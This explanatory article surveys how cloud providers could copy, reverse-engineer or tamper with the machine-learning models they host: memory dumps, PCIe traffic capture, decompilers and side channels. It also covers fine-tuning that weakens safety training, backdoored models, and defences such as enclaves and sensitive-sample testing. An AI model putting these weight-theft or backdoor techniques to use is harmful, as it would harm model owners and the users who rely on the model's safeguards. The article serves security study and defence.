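# How cloud providers can extract and reverse-engineer the machine-learning models they host, and the defences against it

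## Who can see a model that runs on someone else's computers?

A trained machine-learning model is a set of files, and anyone who can read the files can run the model. The companies that build models often rent servers from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, or deliver the model to that company and let it run the service. Either way, the cloud company controls the hardware and may be able to copy the model, study how it works or change it.

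Hosting a model involves three parties. The *model owner* trained the model, or adapted an existing one with its own data, and wants to keep the model secret. The *provider* owns or operates the machines. The *user* sends in a question or an X-ray image and gets an answer back. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes two kinds of service that providers sell. Some rent out virtual machines and GPUs, on which the owner builds its own service. Others sell inference (running a trained model), as AWS does with Amazon Bedrock.

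The owner wants to keep both the model's architecture and its weights secret. The *architecture* is the layout of the network, including how many layers of artificial neurons it has, how large the layers are and how they connect. The *weights* are the numbers the network learned in training. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result on. The largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights.

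Most of the cost of a model goes into producing its weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a leading model as the product of months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing, which a competitor with a stolen copy could run, adapt or resell at almost no extra cost. A competitor with only the architecture would still have to train the model.

### From upload to the GPU

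The owner normally encrypts the weights and uploads them to the provider's storage over an encrypted connection. Encryption at rest and in transit protects the weights from someone who steals the disk or taps the network. When the service starts, a program on the server loads the file into main memory and decrypts it. The server's processor then sends the weights over a link called PCIe to the GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic. The GPU keeps them in its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

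The weights stay in HBM, where the GPU reads them every time it runs the network but never changes them. As Jain and colleagues point out, one readable copy can therefore serve millions of requests, and an attacker who misses something the first time can look again.

The model has to be decrypted somewhere along this path because ordinary arithmetic needs the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet fast enough for models of this size, so they treated full decryption as a requirement of inference. How well storage encryption protects the model also depends on who controls the key. If the owner keeps the key in the provider's key-management service, anyone who takes over the provider, or the owner's administrator account there, can change the rules for using the key and decrypt the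 stored file.

A raw dump of GPU memory is usually orderly enough for an attacker to use. PyTorch and vLLM, which are commonly used to run models, place weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues argue that this regularity alone lets an attacker work out where each layer begins and what shape it has, without the software's own map of the memory.

### Enclaves and attestation

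An *enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, is an area of a machine that the hardware closes off from the machine's operator. The program inside works on decrypted data. The operating system outside can start and stop the program but is not supposed to be able to read its memory, pause it at a chosen instruction or trace what it does. Early enclaves were small. Intel's first version of SGX protected 128 MB of memory (Shanker, Kumar and colleagues, *MazeNet*, 2025), far too little for a modern language model. Newer processors can enclose a whole virtual machine, and some NVIDIA GPUs can join the protected area, an arrangement known as confidential computing. The model's owner still has to trust others, chiefly the chip makers. The language-model company Cohere acknowledges in its *Security Model* that some of the low-level firmware is closed source, so outsiders can check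 that it is genuine but cannot audit it.

*Attestation* lets the owner check that the enclave is real before sending it anything secret. As the enclave starts, the machine computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of the code it has loaded, and the hardware signs them with its own key. The enclave sends this signed report to a key server, along with a fresh public key. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. Only if both are correct does it release the decryption key for the weights, encrypted so that only that enclave can decrypt it. Grover, Tople and colleagues described an early version in *PRIVADO* (2018). The owner uploads a program, verifies it by attestation, agrees on a secret key with the enclave and sends the encrypted weights last. Their system hides the weights but treats the architecture as public.

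Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. A provider that compiled the enclave program could have hidden a leak in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest reproducible builds as one remedy, where each party compiles the program from the same source code and checks that the results match.

### Three positions for the provider

A provider with *full software access* controls the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. Cohere writes that without confidential computing such a provider "can read anything in host memory", and AWS itself says that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. This is white-box access, meaning the provider can inspect the model's files, memory and execution directly. Providers still usually have this access. Jain and colleagues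 wrote in 2026 that most inference runs without confidential computing, partly because of the delay it adds.

A provider shut out by an enclave still runs everything around it. The provider schedules the work, stores the encrypted files, carries the network traffic and can switch the machine off. It can also observe the enclave from outside. Grover and colleagues built an attack that observed only which memory locations an enclave accessed, and used this to predict how the network inside had classified an encrypted image. The predictions were right 97% of the time for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs, on networks whose own accuracy was 99% and 79%. The attack exposed users' data, not the model's weights, but such indirect leaks, called side channels, can reveal models too. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025)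 cites attacks on edge devices through electromagnetic emissions and cache timing. The owner of such a device is in roughly the same position as a cloud provider, since both have physical control of the machine.

A provider with *physical access* can bypass the software. It could fit a recording device to the PCIe link, or attach instruments to the GPU and read its memory. Confidential computing encrypts the PCIe traffic, but Jain and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version controls access to the weights in HBM without encrypting them, so an attacker who bypasses that control in hardware can read them. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access among the risks its design does not fully remove. The research organisation RAND asks for stronger protection for models whose theft would be dangerous. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels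 call for enclaves with protection against physical attack.

A cloud company normally has both software and physical access to its servers, since it administers them and owns or leases the building they are in. An enclave removes the software access, but the company still has physical access to the machine.

Researchers differ a lot in which of these positions they assume the attacker holds. Shanker and colleagues let the attacker control the operating system and firmware, but assume that it doesn't already know the architecture, and they exclude side channels. Jain and colleagues trust the operating system and hypervisor of the serving machine. Their attackers are other customers' machines on the same network, other GPUs on the same high-speed links, and people with physical access to the hardware. They say that their method, which scrambles the placement of weights in memory, would fail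 against somebody who controls the hypervisor, so a good result for it is very little evidence of protection against a provider with full software access.

### How this differs from black-box extraction

In much of the research literature, "model extraction" refers to an attack typically carried out by a user rather than the cloud provider. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines it as copying a model's function with black-box or partial ("grey-box") access and no prior knowledge of its structure or weights. The attacker sends the model many queries and trains a *surrogate model* to give the same answers. Zhao and colleagues describe how attackers refine this process in rounds, using earlier answers to choose more informative queries.

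A provider that can read the weights doesn't need to query the model, so query limits don't stop it. It also gets the original model, while a black-box attacker gets only an imitation. The two threats need different defences. An enclave doesn't prevent black-box extraction, because the attacker learns from answers that the model is supposed to give. Even a provider that can't see inside the enclave could still open an account and query the model. Grover and colleagues explicitly leave black-box extraction out of scope.

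### Different numbers, same model

Very different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function, which matters to both attackers and defenders. A change to the weights that leaves every output the same is called a *function-preserving transformation*.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, two neurons and one output. The first neuron has weights (2, −1) and the second has (1, 3). Both apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output multiplies the two results by 3 and 2 and adds them. For the input (1, 1):

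- First neuron: ReLU(2 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 1
- Second neuron: ReLU(1 × 1 + 3 × 1) = 4
- Output: 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = **11**

Now multiply the first neuron's weights by 4, which makes them (8, −4), and divide its output weight by 4, which makes it 0.75. Then swap the two neurons, each taking its output weight along:

- First neuron, weights (1, 3): ReLU(1 × 1 + 3 × 1) = 4
- Second neuron, weights (8, −4): ReLU(8 × 1 − 4 × 1) = 4
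- Output: 2 × 4 + 0.75 × 4 = **11**

All six stored numbers have changed, but the answer is the same, and it would be for any input. Multiplying the input to ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the division afterwards always cancels the scaling (a negative factor would not work). The order in which the output adds its terms doesn't matter either. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and the scaling factors can be any positive numbers.

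An owner can disguise a network by shuffling and rescaling its neurons. Shanker and colleagues, for example, mix invented neurons in with the real ones, shuffle them, and reorder the next layer's weights so that the output stays correct. A thief can also use shuffling and rescaling to make a stolen file look unlike the original. These changes alone don't stop anyone from using a copy, though, because the disguised network runs just as well.

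### What the hosts promise

A provider can promise by contract not to access a model it hosts, adopt operating rules that limit which employees can reach it, or build machines that its employees have no way to access. The big hosts' public documentation mixes these approaches, and much of it concerns users' prompts rather than owners' weights.

According to the *Data protection* page for Amazon Bedrock, after an owner delivers a model, AWS copies the owner's inference and training software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The owner cannot enter those accounts. This operational isolation protects users from the model owner, but it leaves the owner's own secret less protected, because AWS controls the account that holds the copy and the owner can't inspect it.

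AWS makes a separate and much stronger claim about its own staff in *Isolate data from your own operators*, which states that its Nitro servers have no mechanism for any AWS person or system to log in or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. AWSInsider (2024) reported that one of AWS's stated goals is that the operator "must have no ability to access" customers' data, including model weights. Bedrock's newer inference engine, Mantle, follows the same design. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes servers without remote-login tools, software updates that need a valid signature, and attestation for the services that handle model weights. All Bedrock models now run on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. Since September 2025, owners who rent AWS machines and run the model themselves have also been able to verify by attestation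 what software a machine is running, including on machines with GPUs (AWS, 2025).

These technical measures should protect well against a curious or bribed employee. They offer less protection to an owner who distrusts AWS as a company, because AWS builds the Nitro system that enforces the rule and produces the evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders generally find it hard to verify restrictions on a provider's operators. Here, however, a third party has reviewed the design, and AWS has made the guarantee a contractual commitment in its service terms.

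The "zero operator access" label also has exceptions for users' data. For two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and for possible human review of whatever automated filters flag. This data doesn't include the models' weights, but stored questions and answers are the material black-box extraction uses. The barrier to using them that way is AWS's stated policy that it never trains models on customers' Bedrock data.

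Microsoft says that partner companies' models in its Foundry service run on infrastructure that Microsoft manages, and that the model's owner sets the licence terms and the price. It also tells customers that its AI platforms run on Microsoft's own servers with no live connection to the companies that made the models. That is reassuring for users who worry about the model's maker, but it doesn't address the maker's worry about what Microsoft can see. Google Cloud also offers Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's models as managed services, which customers reach through Google's own endpoints.

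Hardware makers are a better source of technical isolation designed for the owner's problem. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator supplies the cluster, firmware, network and storage, but the weights become readable only inside an attested workload and a protected GPU session. The decryption key is released only after the attestation evidence has been checked, so the owner does not have to trust the platform.

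### Has a provider ever stolen a model?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a cloud provider stealing a model it hosted, but a careful theft might never be discovered. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and the owner has no independent view of the provider's machines.

The crimes on record are of other kinds. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) documents criminals who steal credentials for hosted models and run up bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars for the victims. These criminals use the models but don't take the weights. In October 2026 outside attackers twice broke into Fireworks, which hosts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that the second group of intruders came in through another cloud company, whose machines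 Fireworks used for development, and took datasets and "other AI-related data", which may or may not have included weights. A model owner may therefore also depend on the security of the companies its provider uses.

Whether a large cloud company might ever do it deliberately was the subject of a public argument in November 2025. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), started from the premise that a model's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic's safety policy at the time promised protection against corporate espionage teams. With an executive's backing, Habryka argued, such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have nearly unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude, and could extract the weights without much difficulty. (The Microsoft part is uncertain. An answer on Microsoft's support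 forum describes Claude in Foundry as operated by Anthropic on external infrastructure.)

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in all its cloud environments, but could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the policy excluded this threat, because people at a provider with access to the relevant systems counted as "sophisticated insiders". Habryka thought this stretched the term badly, so that it covered 2,000 or 3,000 people instead of perhaps 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so the question of compliance is now partly historical. The technical question of what would physically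 stop a determined provider is still current, and neither reply answered it.

The two agreed more about motive than about definitions. Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such theft at present levels of AI capability. Habryka thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of the theft, but only about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He expected an attempt to cause a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

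## How can a provider recover the architecture and the weights?

A provider with full software access can usually copy the model instead of reverse-engineering it. It can copy the decrypted weights from memory, or copy the weights file if the file is unencrypted or the provider controls the key.

The files normally contain the architecture too, because the software that runs the model needs it. ONNX, a widely used format for exchanging neural networks, lists a model's operators (single steps such as a matrix multiplication) and their sizes, connections and weights. Models for small devices often come with a similar configuration file. *DnD*, by Wu, Kim and colleagues, describes a tool that recovers models from machine code. The paper excludes models that come with a configuration file, because anyone who has the file can easily read the model from it.

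Reading the weights from a running program takes only a little more work. *Tessera* (2026) describes a test on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer whose processor and GPU share one memory. The attacker recovered every byte of the weights of three small models using ordinary administrator rights, without exploiting any flaw in the operating system. The Jetson is an edge device, but a cloud provider has the same kind of rights over its servers. The main difference is that a server's GPU usually has its own memory, so the provider has to go through the GPU's driver, the software that controls it.

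### How long copying takes

Take Qwen 3 30B, a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba has published. It has about 30 billion weights, which commonly take up two bytes each:

- Size: 30 billion × 2 bytes = 60 GB
- Speed: Jain and colleagues give about 45 seconds for copying 48 GB out of a GPU, or roughly 1.07 GB per second
- Time: 60 ÷ 1.07 = about **56 seconds**

The PCIe link in their server could carry up to 32 GB per second, so a faster method might need only about two seconds. Qwen 3 30B is small by current standards. A model with a trillion weights would take 2,000 GB at the same precision, and copying it at the slower speed would take about 31 minutes. But a model that large would have to be spread over many GPUs, and the provider could copy from them in parallel. Size alone therefore offers very little protection against the host.

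Recovery is harder when the provider can see only part of the system. For example, the owner might deliver only a compiled program, or an enclave might protect the processor's memory but not the link to the GPU. Researchers have studied several such cases, mostly with models much smaller than those cloud companies host today.

### Compiled models

A deep-learning compiler translates a model into machine code for a particular chip, usually to make it run faster. The resulting program is an ordinary one without a list of layers, but it still has to do arithmetic equivalent to the model's. A neural-network *decompiler* works backwards from the program to the model.

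This is possible because every operator follows a fixed formula. ReLU, for instance, always compares a number with zero, however the compiler arranges the code. In *FlatD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the machine code for softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities, in two image classifiers and found it almost identical. They also reviewed four decompilers and found that all of them recognise operators by such patterns, but differ in what else they need and what they recover. For example, NNReverse gets the connections between operators from extra files that the compiler produces, while LibSteal works from the program alone but recovers only part of the architecture.

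*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents a more complete decompiler called BTD. It first uses a small neural network, trained on machine code from known models, to label each function in the program with its operator. Then it runs the program and records which memory addresses each function reads and writes. If one function reads what another wrote, BTD connects the two. Any valid input works, even a meaningless image, because the same operators run every time.

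To find the size of a layer, BTD works out the formula for a single output and checks where its inputs sit in memory. Suppose a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image, and one output depends on the image values at byte positions 0, 4, 12 and 16. Each value takes 4 bytes, so positions 0 and 4 are neighbours in one row, and 12 and 16 are neighbours in the next. The filter must be 2 × 2, and each row of the image must be 12 ÷ 4 = 3 values wide. The formula also shows which addresses hold weights, so BTD can copy the weights and arrange them in the right shape.

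Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 programs, compiled from seven image models and one text model using eight versions of three compilers (TVM, Glow and NNFusion). The largest model, VGG16, has 138 million weights. BTD recovered the model correctly from 59 programs, and experienced users could quickly fix three of the other six. The researchers checked the results by recompiling the recovered models and comparing their answers and confidence scores with those of the originals, using 100 images for most of the image models.

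A small error can change how the rebuilt model behaves. In some versions of ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million weights, BTD got the order of about 73,000 weights wrong in a single layer. That is less than 1% of the total, but the rebuilt model no longer behaved like the original.

Wu and colleagues' tool, DnD, analyses the code without running it. It handles code for the x86-64 processors common in servers and two types of Arm code, one of them for very small devices. The researchers compiled three models with Glow and TVM into 15 programs. DnD recovered the right operators and connections from all 15, and the recovered models gave the same labels as the originals on all 10,000 test inputs. These were small models for edge devices, the largest with 3.4 million weights. In a separate test, the researchers copied the program from a commercial microcontroller board through its debugging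 port and recovered the image classifier it contained.

DnD also doesn't support every operator. Of the 37 widely used models that Wu and colleagues collected, it supported all the operators in 30. A more recent decompiler, described in *NeuroDeX* (2025), handles a newer version of TVM and can partly recover *quantised* models, whose weights the owner has rounded to save space and time. Its results on quantised models are much worse, with a top-choice accuracy score as low as 26.4% for a recovered model under one rounding method.

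None of these results shows that anyone can decompile a large language model from GPU code. Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both exclude GPU code, partly because the tools for disassembling it are poor or missing. They also assume the program isn't obfuscated. Decompilers matter to a cloud provider mainly when a model's owner delivers a program compiled for CPUs and keeps the original files. Models are compiled for servers as well as phones. According to Liu and colleagues, Amazon and Facebook have both compiled models for Intel CPUs.

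### Recording the traffic to the GPU

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) recovered whole models from PCIe traffic alone. In its scenario, a company sells devices with its private model inside. The customer can't get into the processor's protected memory or the GPU, but can open the device and connect a protocol analyser, a commercial instrument for recording traffic, to the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU. A cloud provider could do the same to its own servers.

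The weights cross an unencrypted link as plain numbers, but they are hard to find. Classifying a single image with a small digit-recognition model on one of the GPUs produced about 1.08 million packets, of which only around 20,000 were useful. Packets also arrive out of order, and none is labelled with the type of layer.

Each type of layer makes the GPU run particular small programs, called kernels, which usually come from standard libraries. Zhu and colleagues studied models they already knew and built a database that matches kernels to layer types. They could then identify an unknown model's layers from its kernels, and work out how the layers connect from the memory addresses that each kernel reads and writes. The method assumes that all the layers run on the GPU, since a layer that runs on the CPU would produce no GPU kernels to identify.

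They tested three image models, with between 274,000 and 15 million weights, on three NVIDIA GPUs. Reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes and needed traffic from only one image. The recovered models had the owner's weights and exactly the original accuracy on 10,000 test images. Their layouts differed in ways that don't affect the answers, such as lacking dropout layers, which are used only during training.

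It is uncertain how well this attack would work on a large language model. Qwen 3 30B has 2,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the test. Jain and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026, but they emulated it by recording the transfers in software, and they rebuilt only a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. A language model's weights also normally cross the link only once, when the service starts, but this is a minor obstacle because the provider can restart the server while recording. Encrypting the link, as confidential computing does, is a much bigger obstacle.

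### Reading raw GPU memory

The weights stay in the GPU's memory while the service runs, so the provider can also copy that memory. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) extended NVIDIA's official driver to copy the GPU's memory to the host, and used the copies to study how the GPU keeps track of addresses. A provider that controls the driver could copy the memory in the same way.

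In the TunneLs work, Zhang, Allen and colleagues demonstrate a hidden channel between customers who share one GPU. It carries only about 31 kilobits per second, so sending the 60 GB of Qwen 3 30B would take about six months. Jain and colleagues overstate this result when they credit the work with high-speed theft of GPU memory by a machine that takes no part in running the model.

The modified driver is still a realistic way for a provider to get a *memory dump*, a raw copy of everything in the GPU's memory. The dump is unlabelled and consists of blocks called pages, typically 2 MB each, which the driver can place anywhere in physical memory. In practice, the driver puts most of them next to each other. Under vLLM's default settings, Jain and colleagues found that about 91% of the address ranges for Llama 3.1 8B lay on contiguous pages, as did about 96% of those for Qwen 3 14B.

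The dump therefore contains long runs of weights that are already in the right order. Someone who knows the architecture also knows how long each piece should be. For example, a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of two-byte weights fills exactly 16 pages. The remaining problem is to put the runs in order.

Jain and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had one input with the model's correct output. They tried different orders of the runs until the rebuilt model produced that output. In about eight hours, they could rebuild models of up to 11 GB, equivalent to 16 layers of a LLaMA model. Even the smallest model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, is larger than that, at about 16 GB with two bytes per weight. The search gets harder very quickly as the number of runs grows, since twenty runs have more than two billion billion possible orders. Their defence, CloakLM, breaks up the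 runs so that an attacker has more orders to try.

A provider could probably finish in much less than eight hours. Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that a full dump also contains the GPU's page tables, which record where each page belongs, so an attacker who reads them doesn't need to guess the order of the pages. A provider with full software access could also look up the layout in the serving software. The result from Jain and colleagues is best read as an estimate for someone who has the raw bytes and the architecture but doesn't know how the memory is laid out.

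The architecture may not be much of a secret either, because many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attacker who shares a GPU with the victim and uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, to gain read access to all of the GPU's memory. A provider wouldn't need Rowhammer, but the way the researchers used the memory dump is relevant to providers too.

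*GPUBreach* calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared them with the same statistics for public models. The memory dump took about a minute and a half and the comparison about 15 minutes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored 0.99 against the original Llama 2, 0.29 against Gemma and −0.20 against Llama 3. Once attackers know which public base model the owner started from, they can normally look up its architecture. Jain and colleagues had assumed the attacker already knew the architecture. *GPUBreach* identifies only the model family and leaves rebuilding a working model to future work.

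### Timing, cache and power traces

An attacker who can't read the weights may still be able to measure how long each step takes, how much data moves through memory and the caches, or how much power the chip draws. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) explains how such side channels expose an architecture. The attacker runs many randomly generated networks on the same type of GPU, records the measurements, and trains a model to predict the sequence of layers from them. The attacker then applies this model to a recording of the unknown network and estimates the size of each predicted layer. Another customer on the same server can sometimes collect the measurements, even without administrator rights.

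Li and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they can measure. The weakest can measure only how long each operator takes, while stronger ones can also measure memory traffic and cache statistics. *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022) describes earlier attacks that used the same kinds of signal on GPUs and on reprogrammable chips called FPGAs.

These methods recover architectures much more easily than weights because a layer's running time and memory traffic depend mainly on its size. Multiplying by a weight of 0.3 normally takes as long as multiplying by 0.7. However, a chip's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports using these variations to recover weights from two small NVIDIA computers for edge devices.

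The attack needs physical access and takes five to six minutes per weight, so recovering a million weights one after another would take more than nine years. It may be good enough for a few valuable layers or a tiny network, but it is impractical for copying a language model. Side channels are therefore most useful to a provider when an enclave blocks its access to the model and the architecture is secret. They add very little if the owner has fine-tuned a public base model.

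### What counts as recovering a model

Researchers who say they have recovered a model may mean that they have its exact weights, different weights that compute the same function, or a new model that performs about as well.

Copying the file gives identical weights, and so does reading them directly from memory, as in *Tessera*. Zhu and colleagues also recovered the owner's weights from PCIe traffic, despite small differences in layout. A correctly rebuilt memory dump also gives identical weights, since all its bytes come from the original. Jain and colleagues' check was fairly weak, though, because one correct output makes it unlikely that whole layers are in the wrong place but can't rule out a small mistake that affects only other inputs.

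Compilers merge layers and rearrange weights to save time, so even a decompiler that makes no mistakes may return a network whose weights differ from those in the owner's file but compute the same function. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the models' behaviour. Their test included confidence scores, so it was stricter per input than Wu and colleagues' test, which required only the final labels to match, but Wu and colleagues used 100 times as many inputs. Neither test proves that two models agree on every possible input, but someone who only wants to run the model would hardly care about the difference.

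Black-box extraction produces only a surrogate model. An attacker who recovers just the architecture through a side channel also ends up with a surrogate, because they still have to train the weights. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, which Zhao and colleagues define as how closely the surrogate matches the target model. Fidelity is a stricter standard than similar accuracy, because two models that are each right on 90% of inputs can make their mistakes on different inputs, and so disagree on as many as 20% of all inputs.

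## What can a provider do with a model it has recovered?

A provider that has recovered a model can secretly use the copy for its own purposes, or it can change the model behind the service that the owner still runs. Secret use doesn't change the service, so the owner can't discover it by testing the service. Changing the model alters at least some of its answers, and owners and users can look for those differences.

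### Secret uses of a copy

The simplest use is to run the copy and sell access to it. The provider already has the machines, and its customers would see only the model's answers, so it could sell the model under another name. The copy would also lack the owner's external safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers or bans on abusive accounts, because these aren't part of the weights.

The provider could also *fine-tune* the copy, or train it further on a fairly small set of examples to suit a new task. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, on a single A100 GPU. Each run made five passes through 500 examples. Their method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of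 weights, a correction of the size they used has about 524,000 numbers (2 × 4,096 × 64), about 3% as many as the layer's 16.8 million weights.

The original training of a language model involves far more text. Suppose that each example is 400 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and that the owner trained the model on a trillion tokens:

- Fine-tuning: 500 × 5 × 400 = 1 million tokens
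- Original training: 1 trillion tokens
- Ratio: **one to a million**

The computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so the provider would need about a millionth of the computing that the owner paid for. A harder task might take a thousand times as many examples, but would still cost about a thousandth of what the owner paid.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, unless the owner has managed to make the model resist such fine-tuning, a defence covered later. Companies usually teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, with far less data than they used to teach it language, and further training can partly undo this. Some of the runs by Zhu and colleagues used a set of harmful questions and answers, and the models' behaviour changed measurably within the first pass through the data, so an attempt takes little training. It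 is unclear how often the resulting models obeyed dangerous requests, because the researchers were testing whether an auditor could notice the change.

*Distillation* trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the answers of an existing one, the teacher. A provider might do this to get a smaller model that costs less to run, or to hide where the model came from. Someone who can inspect a fine-tuned copy's internals can recognise it fairly easily by comparing its layer statistics with the original's, as in *GPUBreach*. A student with a different architecture has no matching layers to compare, and it may lose any watermark in the weights.

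Distillation takes more computing than a short fine-tuning run, because the student model has to learn everything that the provider wants to keep. Attackers who don't have the weights can still do it. Zhao and colleagues cite research that reproduced performance like GPT-3.5's with minimal resources. Distillation is easier for a provider that has the weights, because it can query its copy as often as it likes without paying or attracting attention. It can also read the probability that the copy gives to every possible next token, while an outsider may get only the text.

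### Using the copy to plan other attacks

An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Finding one is much easier with the weights. The two-neuron network in the first section gives 11 for the input (1, 1). From its weights, an attacker can calculate that a small increase in the first input raises the output by 8 times that amount (3 × 2 + 2 × 1), while a small increase in the second raises it by 3 times that amount (3 × −1 + 2 × 3). The attacker would therefore start by altering the first input.

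A colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such inputs. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the effect of each one in a single backward pass through the network. An attacker who can only send queries, and who tests the inputs one at a time, needs about 150,000 queries to learn the same thing. Some black-box methods need fewer queries. One is to train a surrogate model and attack that, but an input that fools the surrogate may not fool the original. With an exact copy, the attacker can do all the testing offline and be almost sure that an input that fools the copy will also fool the original.

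The weights also carry traces of the owner's training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in that data. Models tend to fit their training examples a little better than new ones, so an unusually confident answer is a clue. With the weights, the attacker can also inspect the values inside the network and calculate how much further training on the record would change the weights. The change tends to be smaller if the record was in the training data.

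Whether a person's record was in the training data can itself be sensitive. In their survey of attacks on cloud-hosted networks, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on cancer patients' records, where membership in the data reveals the diagnosis. They also describe *model inversion*, which tries to reconstruct training examples, or typical examples of a category, from the model. A hospital that keeps its records on its own machines but rents a server for the finished model could still expose information about its patients.

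### Changing the model behind the service

The most obvious reason to tamper with a hosted model is to save money. Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights, so storing each in one byte instead of two cuts the model from 140 GB to 70 GB. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this kind of compression lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 78.2% to 77.8%. Text classifiers they trained to tell the answers of original and compressed models apart did no better than guessing.

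Some sellers go much further and swap in a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which offer access to well-known models. One advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) reproduced a backdoor attack on VGG-Face, a face-recognition network. The attack retrains selected neurons on images that contain the trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses. The retrained network misidentified every image with the trigger, so an intruder wearing the glasses could pass as someone else. The researchers also retrained a traffic-sign network so that it misread 98.6% of stop signs but recognised other signs as well as before.

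The provider can also edit individual weights without retraining the model. He and colleagues simulated this by adding random noise to between 0.1% and 80% of the weights of a small face-recognition network. When they altered 1% of the weights, the test described below detected the change more than 95% of the time. They didn't measure how much harm the noise did, but even small changes can matter, as with the misordered weights in ResNet18.

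### Testing with specially designed inputs

An owner can check a service by sending it inputs whose correct outputs the owner already knows. The choice of input matters a great deal. Suppose that the provider changes one weight of the two-neuron network, lowering the first neuron's 2 to 1.9:

- Input (1, 3): the output is 20 before the change and 20 after it
- Input (1, 1): the output falls from 11 to 10.7
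- Input (10, 1): the output falls from 83 to **80**

The input (10, 1) reveals the change most clearly, while (1, 3) can't reveal it because the first neuron outputs zero with or without the change.

He and colleagues search for revealing inputs automatically and call them *sensitive samples*. The owner starts with a normal image and uses the weights to calculate how much small changes to them would alter the network's outputs, measured as the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The owner then adjusts the pixels step by step to increase this sensitivity, within a limit that keeps the image looking normal. After doing this for many images, the owner picks a few that together activate as many neurons as possible, since an inactive neuron hides changes to its weights.

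When only the top label was available, one sensitive sample revealed the VGG-Face backdoor 94% of the time, and three revealed it every time. In the stop-sign test, two sensitive samples made detection practically certain, while two ordinary images revealed the tampering only 11% of the time. One sample revealed compression from 32 bits per weight to 8 only 50% of the time, but five revealed it more than 99% of the time. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the published version, reports a detection rate above 99.95% and no false alarms.

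The method avoids false alarms only if the network always gives the same answer to the same input. That is a reasonable assumption for an image classifier that returns a label, but it often fails for language models. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services, with random word choice switched off, and ran the same models themselves. The services' answers never exactly matched those from their own runs, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The method also can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so the owner has to make new samples after each update.

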